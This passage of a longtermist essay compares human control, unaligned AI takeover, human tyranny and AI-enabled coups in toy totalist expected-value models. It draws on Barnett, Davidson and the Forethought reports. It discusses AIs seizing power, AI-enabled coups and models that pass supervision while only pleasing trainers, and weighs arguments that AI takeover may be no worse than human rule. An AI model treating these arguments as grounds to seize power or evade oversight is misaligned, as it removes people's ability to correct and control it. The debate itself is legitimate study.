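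Greenblatt replied that, judged by what Greenblatt would endorse after long thought, the future would keep very roughly 5–20% of its value if left to other humans and 1–5% if left to unaligned AIs, which makes human control about four or five times better. But in another exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt had guessed that AIs that took over might capture 10–30% of the value. Barnett had put unaligned AIs built immediately at 15% of the value of aligned ones, partly out of concern for people alive today. Their guesses about a takeover are closer than their arguments suggest, and Greenblatt's two estimates differ more from each other than the 10–30% guess does from Barnett's.

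### What is known about humans and unknown about AIs

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made a simpler argument in the discussion under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He argued that because we know some humans are totalists but don't know what unaligned AIs would value, it would be surprising if totalist values did better under AI control.

Shah gave a toy model. Suppose that human moral concepts allow for a million different values, one of which is totalism:

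1. Humans hold 1,000 of them, including totalism, and give each the same weight. Totalism gets 1/1,000 of the weight under human control.
2. Unaligned AIs hold *S* values drawn at random from the million. The chance that totalism is among them is *S*/1,000,000.
3. If it is, it gets a weight of 1/*S*.
4. Its expected weight is therefore (*S*/1,000,000) × (1/*S*) = 1/1,000,000, whatever *S* is.

In this model, human control is a thousand times better by totalist standards. But the result depends on drawing the AIs' values at random. Barnett denied that totalism is a lucky accident, because creating many good experiences is a simple goal that many kinds of conscious beings might arrive at. Humans are only slightly totalist, which suggested to Barnett that our level is nothing special and that other minds could easily match or exceed it.

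We can add this view to the model by replacing the random draw with a probability *p* that the AIs hold totalism among their *S* values. Totalism's expected weight is then *p*/*S*. If *p* is 50% and the AIs have 1,000 values, as humans do, human control is only twice as good. If the AIs have 100 values, because they lack many of the human preferences that compete with totalism, AI control is better whenever *p* is above 10%.

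Shah agreed that the model didn't capture how likely totalism was to arise. Shah was unsure whether human totalism was an accident of history, but thought that simplicity alone would not explain it. Humans feel pleasure and pain, and they have empathy. To the extent that these traits lead some people to totalism, AIs without them are less likely to become totalists. Barnett replied that AIs would at least understand what others feel, and that among humans, sharing other people's feelings may not predict utilitarian views. Shah answered that almost all humans have some empathy, so comparisons among them are weak evidence about minds that might have none.

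They also disagreed about what follows from AIs being different. Barnett stressed that AIs might lack the human intuitions that oppose totalism, such as the wish to leave nature alone, while Shah pointed out that they might equally lack the intuitions that support it. Lacking the opposing intuitions matters only if an AI has the supporting ones. An AI with no interest in anyone's welfare won't start creating happy minds just because it also has no interest in wilderness.

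By the end, Barnett conceded in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that there are "some weak reasons" to expect humans to be more utilitarian than unaligned AIs. Shah agreed that a totalist should be very uncertain about alignment work, and even that it could plausibly do harm. They still disagreed about how strong those reasons were, and about whether Barnett could fairly use this uncertainty to argue against slowing AI down.

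### Handing control over later

Keeping humans in control looks like the safe choice for a totalist who isn't sure whether AIs would use the stars better than people. Humans can investigate the question first and hand over control if the answer is yes. Christiano preferred aligned AI mainly for this reason. A commenter known as calebp told Barnett that it gives totalists a reason to support alignment even if they expect human and AI control to be equally good.

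Emre Kaplan had made this point with numbers in a reply to the February 2024 version of the argument. Kaplan thought that because the arrival of advanced AI is probably irreversible, raising the chance of reaching utopia rather than mediocrity by 2% mattered far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett answered that all large changes are hard to reverse, and asked whether it would have been good to delay the Industrial Revolution to keep options open. Another commenter replied that people at the time couldn't have learned much from a delay, but that if they could have, delaying might have been good. The Industrial Revolution's good outcome doesn't show that caution would have been a mistake.

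Barnett gave calebp a different answer. He argued that everyone alive today will be replaced, either by later generations of humans or by AIs, so delay isn't neutral. It keeps options open for the human species, and a totalist needs a reason to think that humans will use those options well. Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett about nearly everything else here, but accepted that an option has value for totalists only if the people who hold it would choose roughly as totalists want.

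We can calculate how likely that choice would have to be. Suppose human control is worth 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, and an AI civilization has a 30% chance of being worth 0.4 and is otherwise worth 0.

- Giving up control now is worth 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.
- Keeping it and never handing it over is worth 0.1.
- Keeping it, and handing it over with probability *w* if the AI civilization would be the good kind, is worth 0.1 + 0.3 × *w* × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.1 + 0.09*w*.

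Keeping control is the best policy if *w* is above about 22%. If humans were certain to make the right choice, keeping control would be worth 0.19. If there is only a 10% chance that they would step aside for a better successor, it is worth 0.109, and a totalist should give up control at once. These values assume that humans never hand control to the bad kind of successor by mistake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz found a similar limit on the value of the option not to settle space.

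Even if humans aren't especially virtuous, waiting lets them test possible successors and choose among them, whereas a takeover installs whichever AI wins. Greenblatt observed that if Barnett's pessimism about human values is right, both human control and AI takeover would waste nearly all of the future's potential value. In the earlier example with 1,000-fold density, the best possible civilization scores 1,000, while humans with a 1% minority score 11. A totalist with Barnett's views should then be very excited about persuading humanity to hand most resources to a carefully designed successor with broadly acceptable moral views, which could produce far more welfare than either human control or a random takeover.

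A newsletter essay from Forethought defends a handover of roughly this kind, to AIs that reflect carefully on ethics. One worry is that such AIs might discover moral truths that people would find alien. The essay replies that if there are objective values, we should normally follow them even when they conflict with what we want, and if there aren't, the AIs will work out an improved version of human values. The second half of this reply is less comforting to a totalist, since those improved values might still not be totalist.

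### Replacement by children and replacement by AIs

In 2025 Barnett returned to the subject in a post about the case for delaying AI. As Barnett reconstructed it, the standard case is that Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* shows that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed, and that delaying AI reduces existential risk. Barnett argued that this mistakenly applies a conclusion about catastrophes that end civilization to a catastrophe that would put a different civilization in charge. Barnett suspected that people who make this argument rely on an unstated preference for the human species.

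Barnett granted that one could build a consistent utilitarian case for delay, for instance by arguing that AIs won't be conscious, will cause immense suffering, or will be less utilitarian than humans. But Barnett complained that advocates of delay rarely argue for these premises in any detail.

To show how little the species itself should matter, Barnett compared a takeover to ordinary generational replacement. Every generation that runs the world eventually dies, and people who didn't exist before take over with values of their own. If we don't regard that as an existential catastrophe, why should it be one when the newcomers are AIs? (For the people who die, Barnett agreed, both are terrible.)

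The comparison works against anyone who objects to replacement itself. It works less well against someone who objects to a loss of total welfare, because they can accept one kind of replacement and reject the other if the two produce different amounts of welfare. Shah gave a reason to expect such a difference in 2024, when Barnett raised generational replacement. He argued that future humans will share far more of our background than AIs will, so their values should be closer to ours. A commenter on the 2025 post likewise pointed to shared genes and culture.

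Barnett replied with a dilemma. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 or 1,000 years ago, so utilitarian values may be fragile, in which case future humans could easily lose them too. If they are robust instead, AIs may well have them. Barnett also raised cases between today's humans and AIs, such as genetically engineered people, human minds copied into computers, and conscious aliens of human-level intelligence who move to Earth. Their values might be very different from ours, but it isn't obvious that a totalist should fear them.

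The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that totalist values are robust among human cultures but fragile outside them. Shah was fairly relaxed about engineered and copied humans, more worried about the aliens, and most worried about superintelligent unaligned AI. We would expect this ordering if the values depend on features that humans share. The history of utilitarianism also fits this possibility, since humans went from having almost no utilitarians to having some without any change of species. Drift between generations can therefore help totalism as well as harm it.

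How much drift matters depends on when values become fixed. Suppose that each human generation preserves 90% of what a totalist cares about in the previous one's values, and an AI takeover preserves 10%. Under human control, 73% remains after three generations, about 10% after 22, the same as under the takeover, and 1.5% after a thousand years, or about 40 generations. Ordinary generational replacement is therefore far less dangerous than a takeover if values become fixed within a lifetime or two, but Barnett's comparison becomes much stronger if they keep drifting away for many centuries. Shah expected people to set values more deliberately in the near future, as AI makes that possible.

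### Does equal ignorance mean equal value?

One commenter on the 2025 post objected that "AI civilization has comparable moral value" is a strong claim, and that calling its opponents speciesist doesn't prove it. Barnett answered that our ignorance is symmetrical, since an AI civilization could be much better or much worse than a human one, and that we should suspend judgment until we have better evidence.

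But someone can be unsure which future is better without expecting them to be equally good. Suppose again that the density is 1,000-fold, and that a human civilization is certain to have a 1% minority, which gives it a score of 11. Suppose also that there is a 75% chance that the AIs have no minority.

| If the AIs have a minority (25% chance), its share is | Expected score of AI control | Human control |
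|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 11 |
| 10% | 26 | 11 |

The AIs probably do worse than humans in both rows, but in the second they do better in expectation. Only the average share matters here, and being uncertain about the AIs' share doesn't make its average equal to humanity's 1%.

When we don't know what AIs will value, the answer also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we treat "more totalist than humans" and "less totalist than humans" as equally likely, we get something like Barnett's position. If we treat a million possible values as equally likely, we get Shah's toy model, in which human control is better by a factor of a thousand. Both approaches are impartial about what we don't know, so we could choose between them only with evidence about how training affects AI goals.

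Neither side has much evidence. Barnett can point out that totalists are a small minority of humans and that developers train AIs on human writing, but an AI can learn what people mean by a good life without wanting anyone to have one. Greenblatt and Shah can point out that some humans do want to create as much welfare as possible. This gives human control an advantage over AIs whose values are unknown, but the size of that advantage is also unknown. Greenblatt said that the 2024 comments weren't a positive case for human control, and that it was embarrassing for the field that existing arguments for human control were so weak.

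In the post, Barnett then uses the interests of people alive today to decide what we should do if the two futures are roughly tied. Defending the post in the comments, Barnett considered a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people die each year, so if AI-driven medicine could have saved all of them, the pause would result in 680 million deaths. The lower risk would save about 82 million lives in expectation, so on these assumptions the pause would be worse for people alive today.

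A totalist can't use this tie-breaker unless the tie is extraordinarily close. Bostrom's reasoning implies that a ten-year delay loses about 10 years out of a billion, or 10⁻⁸ of the future's value. That loss is far larger than the 680 million lives. With 10³⁸ digital minds living for a century each, the supercluster could hold 10⁴⁵ lives over the billion years, and 680 million is less than one part in 10³⁶ of them. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point gains 1% of the difference in value between human and AI control. The pause therefore increases expected welfare if human control would produce more welfare than AI control by just over a millionth. If AI control would produce more, the pause loses welfare both by delaying the future and by making takeover less likely. For a totalist who maximizes expected value, "roughly neutral" can only mean that nobody knows which of these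 is true.

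## 2020 to 2026: where permanent human tyranny ranks

Greenblatt expected most of the value of a human future to come from people who deliberately create happy minds. Under permanent human tyranny, those people lose their resources unless they are the ones who seize power.

This doesn't by itself make tyranny worse than shared control. In the earlier example, people with 1% of the resources got 1,000 units of welfare from each unit of resources and everyone else got one, for an average of about 11. Suppose that everyone starts with an equal share, and we instead give everything to one person chosen at random, who uses it just as they would have used their own share. There is a 1% chance of getting 1,000 and a 99% chance of getting one, so the expected value is again about 11. A totalist who maximizes expected value should be indifferent. (The example leaves out bargaining, which is possible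 only when several people have something to trade.)

But tyrants are not a random sample of people. If only one in a thousand wanted to create happy minds, the expected value would drop to 2. If one in ten did, perhaps after centuries of thinking about ethics, it would rise to about 101. So a tyranny's rank depends mostly on what kind of person takes power and what that person ends up wanting.

### What the ruler does with the stars

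| Use of cosmic resources | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The ruler forbids anyone to leave the solar system | About 0 |
| Glory | Unconscious machines carve the ruler's face into a billion planets | About 0 |
| Happy minds | A tenth of the resources goes to the happiest possible minds | 0.1 |
| Suffering minds | A fifth of the resources goes to minds as miserable as the best ones are happy | −0.2 |

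How the ruler treats people on Earth barely affects these scores. If ten billion subjects live well, they add one part in ten trillion, by the same calculation as for disempowered survival. If their lives are as bad as good lives are good, they subtract the same amount. A future in which a brutal ruler gives a millionth of the stars to happy minds therefore scores ten million times higher than one in which a gentle ruler leaves the stars empty. Most people would find that ranking monstrous, because enough happiness elsewhere can outweigh any cruelty on Earth.

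Cruelty to subjects still matters as evidence, since somebody who enjoys hurting people on Earth is more likely to create suffering minds in space.

A regime can also spread welfare widely and still lose most of the possible value. In the 2025 essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, Oscar Delaney expects that a future under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would miss out on the far greater value that continued moral progress could bring, even if it gave most beings reasonable welfare. Delaney attributes this to the system of government rather than Chinese culture, and notes that Taiwan does much better on liberalism and pluralism.

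### How a tyranny could last

A tyranny that ends is a minor loss on this scale. If it had a 1% chance of ending each century, it would last about 10,000 years on average. That is a hundred-thousandth of a billion years, and most of the stars would still be there afterward.

Tyrannies have ended because rulers died, heirs wanted different things, soldiers refused orders or foreign armies invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can, would make much more durable rule possible. Two things would have to last:

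- **The goals.** People reinterpret written laws, and each generation learns its values afresh. Software can be copied exactly. A regime could store an AI that understands the ruler's wishes in detail, keep copies in many places, and restore any copy that started to differ from the others.
- **The power to carry them out.** AI systems with those goals could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so the regime wouldn't depend on people whose loyalties might change.

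Finnveden and colleagues think that such institutions could probably pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. A description of what the ruler wanted has to survive, even if the ruler doesn't, so the score depends on its contents. A ruler who locks in a detailed code of laws fixes the future's value at once, but if the ruler leaves everything to future heirs, each generation can improve matters or ruin them.

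The 2025 Forethought report *AI-enabled coups* describes how someone might use AI to seize power. It considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters, and warns that they could succeed even in established democracies. Today, even a dictator needs people to fight and to run the government. If AI systems did that work and were loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, that leader could rule without anyone else's consent.

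The report is about seizing a country. To control the stars, the plotters would also have to subdue or outgrow every other country, or reach space first and keep everyone else out.

### Malevolent rulers

The winner might be malevolent. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, looked at four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating people and not caring about morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler, Mao and Stalin seem to have had high levels of several of these traits. Hitler, for example, ordered that the agonizing deaths of men who had plotted to kill him be filmed, and reportedly loved the film.

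Narcissism and sadism would affect the score differently. A purely narcissistic ruler might merely waste the galaxy by filling it with monuments, while a sadistic one might create victims on the same scale. But the two traits tend to occur together, so a narcissistic ruler is more likely than most people to be sadistic.

These traits may also help people gain power, since narcissistic and Machiavellian people are often obsessed with getting it. Althaus and Baumann worry most about someone like Hitler or Stalin having aligned AGI and being able to live forever as an uploaded mind, with nobody left to restrain the ruler's sadism.

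Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence is weak in places. Historians may look harder for signs of a cruel personality in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extreme ideologies may explain atrocities better than personality does. They also note that some people who rose to power in autocratic systems governed fairly well, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Gorbachev. But none of these leaders had to take over the whole world to gain power, so they may be weak evidence about how someone who did would govern.

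### Fanatics and conquerors

A ruler can also do terrible things out of conviction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800.

The essay reports a survey of 1,084 people about eternal punishment. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, chose "forever" in answer to a separate question about how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers. Giving these answers in a survey is very different from creating a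 hell, but a ruler with superintelligent AI could create one.

A hell for existing people would hardly change the score. If one percent of eight billion people were victims, that would be 80 million people, less than one part in 10³⁰ of the 10³⁸ digital minds that the supercluster could support. Even if each victim suffered a million times as intensely as the best minds were happy, the score would be extremely close to 0. A score like −0.2 would require a ruler who used a large share of the stars to keep creating new beings to punish.

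Fanatics might more often score 0 by refusing to let anyone else flourish. The essay suggests they have "fussy" preferences, meaning they object to nearly every way of arranging matter, including ways that contain vast amounts of happiness. For instance, a ruler who thinks digital minds are blasphemous would forbid the most efficient way of producing welfare.

A reply in the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power for its own sake. They have no particular reason to make anyone suffer forever, and they might be open to reflection and compromise. If so, a tyrant who only wants power would be better for the long-term future than one who sincerely believes in a cruel ideology, though not necessarily better than one who sincerely values happiness.

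### Davidson's argument

In January 2025 Davidson (2025), in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, asked whether we should fear such a person more than a misaligned AI. The version published as Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* goes roughly like this:

1. People fall far short of their own moral standards. Current AI models are kinder, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people are.
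2. Training explains the difference. Evolution rewarded selfishness and cruelty when they paid off, and ordinary life often still does. Developers choose what to reward in an AI, and they can monitor its behavior and even its thinking far more closely than society can monitor a person.
3. Future AIs will therefore probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.
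4. But the AI in question has taken over the world, so its alignment must have failed, at least in part. It might still have good goals and lack only the unwillingness to seize power for them.
5. The human has taken over the world too, and is probably much more ruthless and self-obsessed than most people.
6. Humans sometimes want others to suffer, out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange goals would probably have no such desire.
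7. An AI able to take over would be extremely competent, so it would be less likely to make catastrophic mistakes, such as mishandling threats from other powerful agents. A human could do equally well by taking an AI's advice.

Davidson leaned toward thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, without being sure.

A commenter under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, who had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, recalled that various people had already considered the question and decided that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover. After reading Davidson's arguments, the commenter also held this view, though with significant uncertainty.

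A totalist needs to adjust the argument, because its standard for AIs is human morality rather than total welfare. An AI could be patient and honest, take excellent care of every living person and leave all the other stars unused, and the outcome would score about 0. The sixth premise needs less adjustment. If human rulers are much more likely than AIs to want suffering, that weighs heavily against human rule under totalism.

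### How kind current models are

Even the first premise is open to question. A commenter under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* cited several studies in which language models played economic games. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, while human participants cooperated in about 37%. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reliably learned to help one another, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to help. In repeated games, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single betrayal.

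The commenter guessed that Claude was probably more altruistic and cooperative than the median Western person, and that most other models were about the same as people or a bit worse. But the models couldn't keep the money and would have had no use for it, and people might also be more generous if they had nothing to lose. These models are also old, so the results are better evidence that models differ from one another than that today's models are kind.

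Kindness in today's models might not last, either. Davidson worries that future training will consist largely of automated tasks that reward getting things done. Such training could give an AI a drive to make progress every minute and an aversion to running out of time or doing anything the task doesn't require. If such an AI ruled the galaxy, it might use most of it for nothing of value. Davidson still expects some kindness to survive from the rest of its training, and thinks the AI would create a large amount of value.

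How kind an AI is might depend on the job it is trained for. Forethought's version suggests that an AI trained for counseling or teaching would get a lot of practice at being considerate, while one trained for logistics or engineering might get little. Developers could give a programming AI more of this practice by training it in a simulated company, where it has to deal with colleagues and customers, and occasionally rating how it treats them.

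Good behavior under supervision is weak evidence of kindness. A model that cares about people and a model that has merely learned to please its trainers would both pass most tests. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the caring model passes a given test 99% of the time while the other passes 98% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model cares from 50% to only about 50.3%. To learn more, we would need a test on which the two behave differently, and the clearest one is to give the model power that nobody can take back.

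Humans are hard to judge for the same reason. Althaus and Baumann note that many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries, and that intelligent malevolent people can easily lie on a personality questionnaire. Unlike with AIs, we do at least have a record of how people have behaved once in power, and it is bad.

### What a takeover tells us

Even if the average AI is better than the average person, an AI that takes over may be worse than a person who does. Davidson's explanation is that the range of values AIs might have is wider than the range people have. We know roughly what people are like, and most of them want familiar things such as love, friendship and games, but we are much less certain what future AIs will want.

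Suppose a future run by a randomly chosen person is equally likely to be worth 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and one run by a randomly chosen AI is equally likely to be worth 0, 0.4 or 0.8. The AI's future is worth more on average, at 0.4 compared with 0.3. But if only the worst third of each group would ever seize power, the human usurper's future is worth 0.2 and the AI's is worth 0.

Davidson doubts that a takeover reveals this much about an AI's goals. Any agent that judges actions only by their results has a reason to seize power, whether it wants to build a utopia or cover the universe with paperclips. The main restraint on an agent is its respect for laws, property and other people's freedom. Developers might fail to instill that respect but still give the AI good goals.

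Suppose, in the example, that half of AI takeovers come from the worst third of AIs, and the other half from AIs whose goals are no worse than average. An AI takeover is then worth (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2, the same as the human takeover. If fewer than half come from the worst third, the AI takeover is better. The ranking therefore depends a lot on whether training for obedience and training for good goals tend to fail together, and nobody has observed enough failures to know.

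Two comments under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* make the answer depend on how hard alignment is. One, by a user called evhub, accepts Davidson's view if alignment is easy, but expects developers to rely more and more on rewarding results, which would make alignment harder and the AI's values worse. The other suggests comparing a world that just barely fails at alignment with one that just barely succeeds. An AI that was nearly aligned would probably keep some human values. (It could also be more dangerous than an indifferent AI, if the mistake turned it toward creating suffering.)

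Davidson also expects AIs to pursue goals that humans would recognize, because AIs and humans use similar concepts. A critic in the same discussion objected that trained systems often pick up unintended goals, such as spotting rulers instead of tumors in medical images. In reply, another commenter said the example shows that AIs may not want what we ask for, but not that we wouldn't understand what they want. A totalist can agree and still worry, because a galaxy devoted to finding rulers would be worth 0 even though the goal is easy to understand.

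A successful human coup, by contrast, suggests that alignment is working, as a comment under *AI-enabled coups* points out, if AIs conquer a country on someone's orders and then hand over the power. The ruler can therefore probably get whatever they ask for, which makes the future better under a good ruler and worse under a sadist. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* concludes that the worst futures may come from fanatics who misuse obedient AI, rather than from misaligned AI.

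### Killing everyone and keeping them

Some critics thought Davidson's argument overlooked extinction. A commenter under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that an AI is much more likely than a human to kill everyone, since almost no competent human wants humanity to die out.

Another commenter replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors needed soldiers, workers and allies, so they had practical reasons to leave many people alive. A Hitler who could replace anyone with an AI might kill more than 95% of humanity. The critic answered that rulers want people to love or fear them, and that AIs wouldn't satisfy that desire. The reply was that AIs could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human courtier.

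For a totalist, the deaths themselves are a small part of the comparison. The critic's better argument was that people living under a terrible ruler might one day change things, whereas extinction removes that possibility. But as with disempowered survival, the possibility matters only until lock-in.

### Whether rulers improve

A tyrant might become a better person after winning. Davidson notes that selfish and manipulative people often hurt others to get ahead. Someone who already owns the world has less to gain from hurting others. The ruler would also have unlimited wealth, perhaps a very long life, and AI advisers that could explain any moral argument. A careful ruler could wait before deciding what to do with the stars. By Bostrom's reasoning, even a thousand years of thinking would lose only a millionth of the value of a billion-year future.

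However, reflection doesn't reliably help. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics are certain they are right, so they would resist reflection and try to lock in their current beliefs. Some might endorse the same beliefs even after thinking them through. An ordinary narcissist could prefer advisers who praise him, and an obedient AI might do so. A ruler who reflects wisely on what makes a good life could still conclude that a modest, beautiful civilization is better than a huge number of happy minds, which totalists would consider a failure.

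If 5% of usurpers would create happy minds from the start, and reflection persuades a tenth of the others to do so, then 14.5% would create them in total. If reflection persuades a fifth of the others, the total is 24%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether both are far too high, but the difference between them is enough to reverse the ranking.

### How little it takes to reverse the order

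To see this, take an invented example. A tyrant has a 15% chance of producing a future worth 0.1 and a 5% chance of producing one worth −0.2. Otherwise the future is worth 0. The expected value is

(0.15 × 0.1) − (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.005.

An AI that takes over has a 10% chance of producing a future worth 0.1, and otherwise its future is also worth 0. Its expected value is 0.01, twice the tyrant's. The tyrant is more likely to create a good future, but its 5% chance of creating mass suffering brings its expected value below the AI's.

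| Change to the example | Tyranny | AI takeover | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.01 | AI takeover |
| The tyrant's chance of a good future rises from 15% to 25% | 0.015 | 0.01 | Tyranny |
| The tyrant's chance of mass suffering falls from 5% to 2% | 0.011 | 0.01 | Tyranny, barely |
| The tyrant's chance of mass suffering rises from 5% to 10% | −0.005 | 0.01 | AI takeover |
| The AI's chance of a good future falls from 10% to 4% | 0.005 | 0.004 | Tyranny, barely |

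Each of these changes is well within the range of reasonable disagreement. In the fourth row, the tyranny also ranks below empty extinction. If aliens or another species would use the stars after humans died out, empty extinction would be worth 0.03, as in the earlier example, and would rank above both takeovers in every row.

The example favors the AI by assuming it has no chance of causing mass suffering. If the AI, like the tyrant, had a 5% chance of producing a future worth −0.2, its expected value would be 0. Davidson's sixth premise therefore matters more to a totalist than whether models are polite, but there is very little evidence for or against that premise.

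### Whether to prefer a coup to the risk of AI takeover

The size of the gap between human and AI takeover matters, as well as their order. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, commenters considered the view that human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. One took this to mean that human takeover loses 10% of the future's value and AI takeover loses about 100%. On that view, a coup is better than no coup whenever the probability *p* of AI takeover without one is above 10%, because a coup keeps 0.9 of the value and going on without one keeps 1 − *p* in expectation. Many people who study AI risk think *p* is above 10%.

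The invented example gives a very different answer. Suppose again that shared human control would be worth 0.3. A tyranny worth 0.005 is never better than risking an AI takeover worth 0.01. A tyranny worth 0.015 is better only if an AI takeover is otherwise at least 98% likely. People who rank tyranny just above AI takeover can therefore disagree about whether to tolerate a coup if they differ on how much worse both outcomes are than shared control.

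The 10% threshold also assumes that the coup succeeds and ends the danger from AI. A successful coup might reduce that danger, for instance by ending the race between companies in that country. But a reply under *AI-enabled coups* argues that the attempt itself would give misaligned systems an easy opportunity, because the plotters would have to trust AIs to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control those AIs. If half of such attempts ended with the AIs keeping power, a coup would preserve only 45% of the future's value on average. It would then be worth attempting only if the risk of AI takeover were otherwise above 55%.

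## 2025 to 2026: ranking outcomes by their share of the best achievable future

Whether a coup could be better than risking an AI takeover depends on how good shared human control would be. The examples so far have put it at 0.3 for illustration. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, MacAskill (2025) estimated that a future that avoids catastrophe will on average achieve 5–10% of the value of the best achievable one. MacAskill was considering many moral views, not just totalism.

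The series splits the value of the future into two factors:

value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

Suppose the chance of surviving this century is 80% and a surviving future is worth 0.1. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

- Perfect safety would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 0.02.
- Making every surviving future the best one would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 0.72.

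The second gain is 36 times as large as the first. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

The second gain is larger whenever the chance of surviving exceeds the value of a surviving future. The first four rows below use figures from the series, and the last is for someone who expects AI to destroy nearly everything of value.

| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Gain from perfect safety | Gain from a perfect future | Ratio |
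|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 361 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 65% | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Here, humanity fails to "survive" if something happens by 2100 that locks in a future worth almost nothing, which the supplement to the series defines as within 0.001 of zero. Extinction usually counts as failing to survive, and so does disempowerment by a valueless superintelligence that leaves everyone alive. The older definition of existential catastrophe similarly grouped these outcomes together. But an AI takeover worth 0.01 counts as surviving, even if it kills every human. MacAskill and Philip Trammell, who wrote the supplement, admit that this can be unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control instead, but thought the boundary was too blurry and that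 futures without human control could have real value.

Different ways of failing to survive may also differ in value. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilization if only humans died out, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space at around 50%. Together, these estimates imply about a 75% chance that another civilization would settle it. If that civilization did as well as we would, extinction that left no AI behind would be worth 0.075, while takeover by a valueless AI that kept others out would be worth 0.

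### Why the best futures are a narrow target

One might expect freedom and material abundance to bring a future close to the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays together, describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war has ended, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds. The essays argue that a future like this could still lose most of its potential value through a single moral mistake, perhaps without anyone in it noticing. They give many examples:

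- **Population size.** On totalism, a small population of very happy people could waste nearly everything. On some rival theories, a huge population of less happy people would be the mistake.
- **Digital minds.** People might own digital minds like any other software and leave them much worse off than they could be. But letting them outvote humans would be a disaster on views that give human values special importance.
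- **Welfare.** A galaxy of machines in constant bliss might be ideal for a hedonist, and nearly worthless to someone who thinks a good life needs knowledge and friendship.
- **Space.** If whoever reaches a star first can keep it, a few people might end up with almost all of them.

Some mistakes on the essays' longer list, such as creating too many identical lives, don't matter to a totalist. But a future must still do well on several things at once to be worth much under totalism, because these factors multiply. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a model in which a future's value is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. Even a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only about 0.034.

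If we apply the model to the four factors behind total welfare, from the share of resources used to average welfare, the expected value is 1/2⁴, or about 0.06. The factors probably aren't independent, though, because a civilization that wants to create happy minds is likely to do well on all four, while one that doesn't is likely to do badly on most. If all four always had the same value, the expected value would be 0.2. So the model may underestimate the value of the average future, but it also ignores the possibility that average welfare is negative.

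### Value that keeps growing and value that levels off

How narrow the target is depends on how value grows with resources. Under totalism, value grows roughly in proportion to resources, because two identical galaxies contain twice as much welfare as one. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, far more than there are in the supercluster Bostrom considered. If nobody else would use the other galaxies well, an ideal civilization that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

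On a linear view, using all the galaxies isn't enough either, since the best use of a galaxy may be far better than almost any other. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to how much human experiences vary. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought. In a survey they cite, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most. Memories are a crude measure of welfare, but if the experiences of similar human brains can vary this much, those of designed minds could probably vary far more.

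On other views, value levels off. A comfortable civilization around one star might already be most of the way to the maximum, and adding galaxies would make little difference. But most views of this kind turn out to be demanding too:

| How value grows | What it takes to get most of the value |
|---|---|
| In proportion to resources (totalism) | Nearly all reachable resources, put to nearly the best use |
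| Levels off for the universe as a whole | Much the same |
| Levels off for humanity's contribution, with good and bad counted separately | Almost no suffering anywhere |
| Levels off for humanity's contribution, after subtracting bad from good | A fairly modest amount of good on balance |

The second row is demanding because the universe probably contains a vast number of other civilizations. Humans can therefore change the universe's total only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost a straight line over such a small range.

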